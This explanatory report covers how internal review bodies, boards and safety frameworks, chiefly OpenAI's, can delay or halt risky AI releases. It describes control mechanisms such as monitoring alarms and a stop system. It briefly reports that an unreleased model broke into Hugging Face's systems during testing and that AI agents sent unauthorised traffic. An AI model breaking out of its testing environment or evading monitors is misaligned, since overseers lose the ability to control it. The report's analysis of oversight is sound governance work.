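# Internal review bodies and their power to halt or delay risky AI deployments

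## What it means for an internal review to bind an organisation

An internal review body is a team, committee or office inside an organisation that assesses a system's risks and reports on whether it should go ahead. AI companies have safety teams and board committees, and government agencies have inspectors general, who can audit whatever the agency runs, including its AI. When these bodies consider a system dangerous, some can only write a report, which the head of the project may disregard, while others can refuse approval and make the project wait until they agree. A review binds the organisation when the people running the project cannot override a refusal.

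*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those who hold this capacity must answer for failing to use it. Warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a stop do not count as control. The paper also separates technical control (whether anyone can stop the system) from institutional control (whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). An organisation needs both, because stopping a system takes a shutdown command that works and someone who is allowed to issue it.

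### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company is building a large language model called Alder, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Real developers divide the work in different ways.

Alder begins with a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model for weeks or months until it performs well on a huge body of text and practice tasks. The head of research decides to start the run. During the run, the safety team tests intermediate copies for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks. If the results alarm the team, it tells the head of research, who can end the run. An engineer with access to the chips could also end it, but has no authority to do so.

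The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use Alder. A research manager gives several hundred colleagues access, and they use it to write code and run experiments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists misuse by insiders, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the risks that arise before any public release. Yet outsiders know least about this stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. A public release brings scrutiny, and companies often respond when users find a problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that staff use gives outsiders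 no such signal. It is also unclear how companies decide to deploy internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research from 2025 suggesting that internal governance of these decisions may be largely absent. In Alder's case, the safety team hears about the rollout on the day it happens.

Before public release, the review becomes more formal. The safety team tests the finished model with its safeguards on and may assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that Alder is safe enough for a stated use. Product managers propose a release date. The chief executive makes the release decision, and a committee of the board may receive a briefing or hold a power of its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the loop that risk-management standards call for at this stage, in which the company assesses the risk, adds safeguards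 and assesses again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company adds more safeguards, halts the release or recalls a model already on the market. Some risk always remains after the safeguards, and someone has to accept it on the company's behalf. The company can also release Alder gradually or only to vetted customers.

After release, the company can still withdraw Alder from its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall copies that others may hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible steps like this exists only if someone can stop them beforehand. They add that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A reviewer who first sees Alder a week before launch has missed most of these decisions.

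### The reviewers and the three lines

The safety team's employees test the model and write up their findings. They know the system better than any other reviewer, but they often work under executives who want to release it. To make testers more independent, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises companies to put development and testing under separate management.

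A board committee is a small group of the company's directors. The board can replace the chief executive, so a committee acting with the board's powers has authority that no safety team has. Its weakness is limited access to information. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, notes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

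Internal audit is an office independent of management that checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board. Inspectors general do comparable work inside public bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 statutory inspectors general in the US federal government, who report both to the head of their agency and to Congress. They can recommend changes but cannot compel an agency to make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026).

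The "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, is usually used to describe how such reviewers relate to one another. The first line is the people who deliver the product and manage its risks day to day. The second line is specialists in risk, security or legal compliance, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that a July 2026 revision, now among the IIA's *Statements of Position*, keeps this core structure.

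At an AI company, Schuett would put research and product managers in the first line, the risk management and legal teams in the second, and an internal audit team in the third. Safety teams could also do second-line work, but Schuett observes that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management and thinks companies arguably should not give them that role.

The three lines model gives no reviewer the power to stop a release. Risk specialists are part of management, and the IIA's earlier position paper says they are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal auditors are independent, and to stay so they take no management decisions, including whether to approve or refuse a release. An auditor can examine whether the company's release gates and override controls work, and can tell the board if they do not. Gomez and colleagues propose this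 kind of examination as one layer of audit for AI developers. But a company that wants a reviewer's refusal to be binding has to create that power by a separate rule.

Schuett collects several other weaknesses of the model from the literature on banks and other firms: managers are rewarded more for profit than for caution, and risk specialists are too close to the profit-seekers, may lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what managers choose to show them. Several layers of review can also leave everyone assuming that someone else is dealing with the risk. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75 per cent said that their organisation followed the model, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, so an organisation's use of the model is weak evidence that anyone there can halt a deployment.

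### From advice to the off switch

The weakest power a reviewer can have is to give advice. Alder's safety team sends a recommendation to the chief executive, who is free to reject it or leave it unread. Advice can still work, and may work most of the time in a company whose leaders trust their safety team. But it depends on persuasion, so it is least reliable when a competitor has just launched and the leaders badly want to proceed.

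A right to be heard also obliges the chief executive to receive the objection before deciding, and perhaps to answer it in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record, made before the company acts, of who challenged the decision and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. They warn against logging the challenge afterwards, since that is evidence only that somebody listened. Even if the record is prompt and honest, the chief executive can still reject the safety team's objection.

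A reviewer with the power to delay can hold Alder back for a fixed period or until a particular test is complete. This leaves time to gather evidence, alert the board or repair a safeguard. When the delay ends, the decision returns to the people who wanted to release it.

A veto does not expire. Before a rocket launch, every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, nobody has to win the argument. A veto this strong is hard to create inside a company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes making an in-house ethics board's decisions legally binding as very difficult, if not impossible. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, although the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only external board whose decisions were binding, and its power covered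 content moderation on social media. An internal veto usually rests only on company policy, which employees must obey and directors can change.

Finally, a reviewer may physically control the off switch. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull the andon cord to stop production, and nobody may punish the worker for it. Pulling the cord both makes the decision and carries it out. At Alder's developer, the equivalent would be a release program that cannot run without a digital key held by the head of safety. With an ordinary veto, the head of safety relies on engineers to comply. The engineer who could cut short the training run also has physical control, but has no authority to use it and would probably be fired for doing so.

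### Five questions for any arrangement

A reviewer's place on this scale depends on the answers to five questions, which a job title or committee name does not reveal.

How far a review binds an organisation depends partly on what triggers it. A strong veto over "major releases" is worth little if the product manager decides which releases are major. Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee stop powers that exist on paper but have triggers so narrow that the powers never apply. Many AI developers tie their triggers to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra requirements begin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers apply these thresholds unevenly, with some barring release once a threshold is crossed and others requiring further safeguards.

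A review process should specify who makes the final decision. "The company" is too vague, because it doesn't identify anyone who can hear an objection or explain afterwards why the deployment went ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named person. A committee can also hold the power if its rules fix who votes and how many votes it takes to refuse.

Whether a review binds also depends on the default, meaning what happens if the reviewer says nothing or has not finished. Reviews of new AI systems often run late, and signs of trouble can take time to interpret. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. If silence counts as consent, a development team can defeat a review by setting an early deployment date or handing over the model late. Treating silence as refusal means that such delays hold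 up the team's own deployment, which gives it a reason to provide what the reviewers need.

Whether a review binds an organisation depends partly on who can override the reviewer and whether they must give reasons. Most organisations want some way to overturn a mistaken refusal. *How to design an AI ethics board* proposes one option, which is to let the company's directors override an ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. An executive can also get around a refusal without formally overriding it, by redefining the release so that it falls outside the rule or by replacing the reviewer with someone more agreeable. It therefore also matters who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewer.

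The last question is what happens to someone who ignores a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish having to explain a decision from facing a consequence for it, such as correction or a sanction. If an engineer releases Alder against an order and the company only asks for an explanation, the next engineer will know that ignoring an order carries no further consequence.

### The same objection under two rules

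Ten days before Alder's public release, testers find a way around its safeguards and obtain working instructions for breaking into a corporate network. The safety team objects in writing and needs three weeks to build and test a fix. The table sets out two rules Alder's developer might use to handle the objection.

| Question | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | The head of product classes a release as major | Any move to staff use or public release, for every model above a fixed size |
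| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive, after considering the safety team's report | The head of safety, whose written approval every release needs |
| What is the default? | The release goes ahead on the planned date | The release waits |
| Who can override? | The chief executive, without giving reasons | A board committee with no executives on it, by recorded vote and with written reasons |
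| What happens to someone who ignores a halt? | The rule provides for nothing | Dismissal; the release program also needs the head of safety's key |

Under Rule A, the chief executive reads the objection, weighs it against a rival's launch the week before, and keeps the planned release date. The company releases Alder with the flaw, and nobody has broken a rule. The objection could have delayed the release, but that depended entirely on the chief executive's judgement. If the head of product had called Alder a minor update, there would have been no report.

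Under Rule B, the head of safety withholds approval and the release date passes. The chief executive can appeal to the board committee. If the committee sides with the chief executive, the company releases Alder, and the minutes record who voted for release and why. If it doesn't, the company spends the three weeks on the repair. The evidence, the people and the pressure from the rival are the same as under Rule A.

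Small changes would make Rule B ineffective. If approval became automatic ten days after a request, the release would go ahead while the team was still testing its repair. If the chief executive could dismiss the head of safety at will and appoint a successor the same afternoon, the successor could sign the written approval that the rule still required. Rule B is also a company policy, so the full board could repeal it the night before the launch. To prevent that, the company would have to owe the commitment to an outside party under a contract or a statute.

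## How safety reviews feed into release decisions at AI companies

OpenAI publishes rules on who reviews a new model and who decides whether to release it. The most important are in its Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before it proceeds. OpenAI's rules are much closer to Alder's Rule A than to Rule B, because a group of senior staff reviews the evidence and advises the chief executive, who decides. However, the trigger for review is tighter than Rule A's, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Since August 2026, the company has also added checks on training and internal deployment, some of which stop the work unless somebody clears it.

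Other developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, have their own safety frameworks and may divide the decision differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees how the company applies the policy. The companies do borrow from one another. OpenAI notes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its two main reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

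### What sets off a review

The 2025 version of the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research itself). Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model would reach High if it could automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also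 need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

OpenAI has to review any new or updated deployment that could plausibly cross a threshold, unless an existing report deals with the risk. This includes every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) meant for outside users, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, and small updates that turn out to make a model much more capable. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal group of OpenAI leaders that reviews risk evidence and makes recommendations to the chief executive, decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases.

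Internal deployment can also trigger a review. The framework covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, even if only OpenAI's employees use them. The agents must be significant and substantially more capable than earlier systems. The safeguards for staff use depend on the type of risk. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's guidelines call for protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. If a model reaches High in biology, they call for security controls, but they call for safeguards against misuse only before external deployment.

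Words such as "plausible" and "substantial" leave room for judgement, and the SAG can settle a doubtful case only if someone refers it. Risks outside the three categories don't start the process. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company now handles persuasion through other policies and misuse investigations.

### From test results to a recommendation

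The review starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

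The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. If there is too little evidence to decide, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies. Test scores alone do not determine the SAG's conclusion, because the group also weighs how reliable the tests are.

A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. This describes the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work. It also estimates the residual risk that the safeguards leave. After reading both reports, the SAG has three options:

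- It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend deployment.
- It can ask for more testing of the safeguards.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend better ones or different conditions of deployment.

The SAG has no option that would itself stop a release. Even the third finding is a recommendation about how to proceed safely, and under the framework the SAG should try to make its advice "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In Alder's case, the SAG might suggest releasing the model only to vetted customers until the three-week repair is done. A chief executive under commercial pressure may accept that more readily than an outright refusal.

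The SAG also considers what other companies have released. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these demanding conditions.

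### The chief executive's decision

The SAG sends all its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the residual risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named decision-maker, and this arrangement comes close, although the framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public when a delegate has decided.

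Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the SAG is still waiting for test results on the planned release date, the chief executive may go ahead. The same clause lets the chief executive withdraw a dangerous model at once, without convening a committee. A narrower rule would be enough for that emergency, however. It would let leadership stop a deployment alone but require the SAG's view before starting one.

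The framework bans the release of a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but it allows a release to go ahead without the SAG's opinion. The chief executive makes the final judgement on whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the ban offers little protection when the SAG and the chief executive disagree about them.

Suppose Alder's developer had adopted these rules. Ten days before launch, the SAG reads about the flaw and finds the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive can wait three weeks, limit the release to vetted customers, or judge the remaining risk acceptable and launch on time. If the SAG asks for more testing instead, the chief executive can choose not to wait for it. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, to give employees a summary on request (within limits for sensitive information), and to publish its reasons for major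 deployments, but it does not promise that the chief executive will answer the SAG's objection in writing before the launch.

The SAG's members also depend on the person they advise, because leadership appoints them and their chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives, while reappointment preserves experience. But a chief executive who is tired of a persistent objector can wait for the term to end and choose someone else, since the framework doesn't require a reason. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so a majority of members who oppose a release cannot outvote a chair who favours it.

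The SAG itself approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides when to ask for a deep dive on a model that may be near the Critical threshold. These powers shape what OpenAI tests for and how thoroughly. They could matter a lot early in a model's development, when there is still time to change the safeguards, but they don't allow the SAG to hold back a finished model.

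The board sits above the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and can demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, so it can stop a release if the directors choose to act. However, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell them about a disputed release beforehand, and a reversal comes too late once the company has published a model's weights.

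An OpenAI employee who thinks someone has broken the rules of its Preparedness Framework can report it through the company's procedure for raising concerns. OpenAI says it will investigate and, if it confirms the report, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it lists no penalties. The framework allows the chief executive to release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so doing so would not break the rules.

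### The clause that halts development

In each of the framework's three categories, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the only halt the framework itself requires, so it matters who can trigger it.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. One part of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that outside experts thought the incident might already meet this description. However, the framework's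 clause on Critical models takes effect only when OpenAI concludes that a model is Critical, and the framework gives outsiders no role in that decision.

OpenAI also controls when the halt ends. Read literally, the clause requires the company to specify adequate safeguards, which it could do on paper. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written plan should not be enough to resume work. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether safeguards meet that standard. The clause is best understood as the company's commitment to halt its own work, which the SAG can recommend that it do.

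### What changed after the first version

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has had an advisory role since the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, marked "beta", was published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). That version made the chief executive or a delegate the default decision-maker, allowed leadership to act without the SAG, and gave the board the right to reverse decisions.

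Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing it only if it scored high or below. The 2025 version dropped the two lowest levels and requires OpenAI to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This lets reviewers examine each safeguard more closely than a single score did, but it also makes a breach harder to prove, because they can no longer point to a score that bars release.

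The board had better guarantees of information in 2023. OpenAI consulted it on appointments to the SAG, and the SAG's chair shared each case with the board when sending it to leadership. The technical Preparedness team also sent the board a monthly report, and directors were to receive appropriate documents without having to ask. In the 2025 version, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can require reports. The board has the same power to reverse a decision, but directors now have fewer guarantees of learning about a dispute in time to use it. Schuett identified this weakness in boards generally.

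Outside checks also became more conditional. The 2023 version committed OpenAI to independent audits of its evaluations and recommended a safety drill at least once a year. Under the 2025 version, the company uses outside evaluators when they are available and it thinks a deployment warrants them. It has also replaced the drills with continuous testing of its safeguards. However, the 2025 version explicitly covers agents that only staff use and requires a fuller explanation of how each safeguard works.

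*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the first version, welcomes the board's power to overrule the chief executive because it gives directors an option short of dismissal. The critique argues that whoever can overrule a decision is, in theory, the one making it, but it questions how the board can be sure of being consulted and whether directors would feel able to use the power. Its main objection is that the framework treats decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way. It proposes letting any of the four groups in the process, from the technical team up to the board, block a risky step. The 2025 revision did not adopt this proposal.

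### A second framework, for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer document counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The newer document also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI describes its work on that risk as exploratory.

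Its release rule resembles a veto in that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, and may be deployed. The document doesn't say who gives this approval. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how deployment decisions work, and that appendix makes the chief executive the final decision-maker, so the same person has the final say under both frameworks.

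The newer framework adds a requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. A reviewer could later point to one of those conditions and argue that the company should reopen the decision. However, the SAG and outside experts contribute to this justification "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI can complete it without either.

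The framework also gives a role to a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's legal provider of these models in the EU. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but the framework doesn't give them an explicit right to refuse or delay a release.

The newer framework covers internal deployment more narrowly than the Preparedness Framework does. The process applies to models that OpenAI has released externally and, "in some cases", to models used internally, but for internal models it covers only risks that arise from evading oversight. A model used only inside the company that gave dangerous help with biology would fall outside this part of the newer framework, though the Preparedness Framework might cover it.

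### New checks on training and staff use

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its rules for the stages before release. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The harm happened during testing, so a review that starts with a finished model would have come too late to prevent it.

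OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes automated monitors that check models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

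Under this rule an unresolved alarm should stop the work, which reverses the default in the Preparedness Framework, where an unfinished review need not delay a release. The teams can act without persuading the chief executive, and pausing one training job costs far less than cancelling a launch. But the rule still depends on people, because OpenAI says only that it expects the teams to pause and doesn't explain what happens if the research team wants to continue and the safety team does not.

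*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, an OpenAI system that automates part of this process. Each research job gets an identification number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job is still permitted. Once a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models, rather than in the code of each job, because researchers constantly change that code.

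Every OpenAI research job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, so whoever approves safety cases can block work by withholding approval. Raj does not report who that is. If the project's managers cannot overrule that person, OpenAI has created a veto over part of its research, but if the approver is one of those managers, the requirement mainly makes the project keep its paperwork in order. OpenAI's standard for safety cases is also still developing. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered early guidelines for them.

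The company introduced a compulsory test of its Astra model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before wider use by staff. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls this a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate". Of these checks, this test is the closest to what Alder's safety team lacked when it learned about the internal rollout on the day it happened.

By November, OpenAI was describing a sequence of reviews for its models generally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This clearly improves coverage, because internal deployment now has its own review. The SAG's role is less clear, because OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" could reflect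 the larger number of decisions, many of them too minor for a group of senior leaders. It could also mean that a model can reach staff without the SAG having reviewed it. The Preparedness Framework is firmer, since it makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment within the framework's scope.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Constantin reported this as a rewrite, undertaken because OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026.

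OpenAI has kept using the old version of its framework in the meantime. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* used that version to class Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI was still working on rules for safety cases in training. On 5 November, it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them. OpenAI rated that model Critical too, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

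OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before an update. OpenAI still handled Astra with stronger safeguards than those of 2025. It described the new checks mostly in separate announcements, which explain the technical safeguards in more detail than they explain who can refuse a release. The April 2025 framework remains the fullest statement of who has that power. It gives the final decision to the chief executive, and the board can reverse it.

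The table compares OpenAI's published rules. "Not stated" means that the description of the rule does not settle the point.

| Rule | Reviewer | Final decision-maker | Default | Override route | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | SAG, using the Preparedness team's evidence | Chief executive or delegate | No deployment above medium risk after safeguards; leadership need not wait for the SAG | Leadership can reject the SAG's advice; the board can reverse leadership | Tests and limits during development; no separate approval for staff use |
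| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | No deployment of a High model without sufficient safeguards; leadership need not wait for the SAG | Leadership can reject the SAG's advice; the board can reverse leadership | Significant agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | SAG and outside experts, as available and appropriate | As in the April 2025 framework | No deployment if residual risk exceeds acceptable levels | As in the April 2025 framework | Some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
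| Alarm rule, August 2026 | Safety, security and research teams | The same teams | Pause if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Not stated | Training and tests with tools for models at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol model; all use of Astra with tools |
| Safety cases for research jobs, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Every job that uses a model as an agent needs an approved safety case | Not stated | Research jobs |
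| Reviews between stages, November 2026 | A safety review, which the SAG may examine | Chief executive or delegate, where the April 2025 framework applies | The model stays at its current stage until a review | The board, where the April 2025 framework applies | Yes, as a separate stage |

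## Board committees and trusts with power over releases

OpenAI has given its strongest written power to halt a release to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The power rests mainly on agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. These commitments are harder to repeal than a company policy such as the Preparedness Framework because the attorneys general can go to court to enforce them. Anthropic instead has a trust that elects most of its directors but cannot veto a release.

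### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began as an advisory body. The board created it in May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Its original members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The employees knew the models well but were partly reviewing their own work, and Altman was helping to write advice about decisions he would have to carry out.

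OpenAI reorganised the committee at the end of that review, as described in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the employees left. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It would also approve the framework that sets the criteria for launching a model.

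OpenAI wrote that the committee would have this authority "along with the full board". That could mean either body can delay a release on its own, or that the committee needs the board's support. The difference would matter if most directors wanted to launch. The board set out the committee's powers in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

### The agreements with the attorneys general

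State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave them leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI's original plan would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects while a separate company controlled the technology. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI instead turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) under the nonprofit's control.

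The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers safety decisions and the SSC in paragraphs 8 to 11.

Paragraph 8 requires the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when deciding safety and security issues. The board may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The same duty applies to the SSC's own decisions, and the company had to write it into its certificate of incorporation. A director therefore can't lawfully oppose a halt because it would reduce sales, but could still oppose one by arguing that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfil its mission. It would be hard to tell the two motives apart without a record of the directors' reasoning.

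Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. An approval right would normally let the committee block a release by withholding approval. But this right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, when OpenAI had publicly described only a power to delay. OpenAI had to give the contract to the California attorney general but has not made it public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company needs the committee's approval to launch or can launch unless the committee objects. In the second case, a committee short of time or information could miss its chance to object.

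Paragraph 10 keeps the SSC's chair off the company's board. Kolter, the chair, sits only on the foundation's board, while the other members may sit on both. He can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security. This access makes him less dependent on executives for information, but paragraph 10 gives him no right to hear about a problem that executives don't report to the company's board.

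Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. This matters because the Preparedness Framework covers only three kinds of severe harm. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

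The memorandum is less clear about what the SSC can do before a release. Paragraph 11 mentions halting releases, but not training runs or internal deployment. The committee might be able to pause a training run as a "mitigation measure", since paragraph 9 gives it oversight of development as well as deployment. But if the company disputed such an order, the committee would have to rely on this general wording. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during testing, where the SSC's power is least certain.

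Delaware secured nearly the same commitments on the SSC. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. But they made that authority more secure, because in 2024 OpenAI's board could have withdrawn it without telling anyone outside the company.

### Who could undo a halt

The agreements give the chief executive no power to overrule the SSC. The foundation's board has more scope to overrule it because the SSC is a committee of that board. The foundation must notify the California attorney general before materially changing the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require the attorney general's consent. Abolishing the SSC's power to halt releases would probably break the promise in paragraph 11 that the SSC "will continue to have" it. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and neither side can end the memorandum without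 the other's written agreement.

Replacing the committee's members might be easier. The memorandum requires a chair from outside the company's board, but it doesn't protect any member from removal. Suppose Alder's developer had the same arrangement, and ten days before launch its committee refused to approve the release. The nonprofit's board could replace two members with people who favoured the release. This would not change the committee's authority, so the duty to give notice might not apply. The attorney general could argue in court that the directors had betrayed the charity's mission, but the case could easily last longer than ten days.

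Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, identifies two further sources of pressure in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The first is that shareholders can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and could use this power against directors who put the mission ahead of returns. The second is that the foundation stands to receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group argues that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed and might bias the SSC. Paragraph 8 should prevent directors from acting on that reason, since the foundation is itself a shareholder, but they will still know about it.

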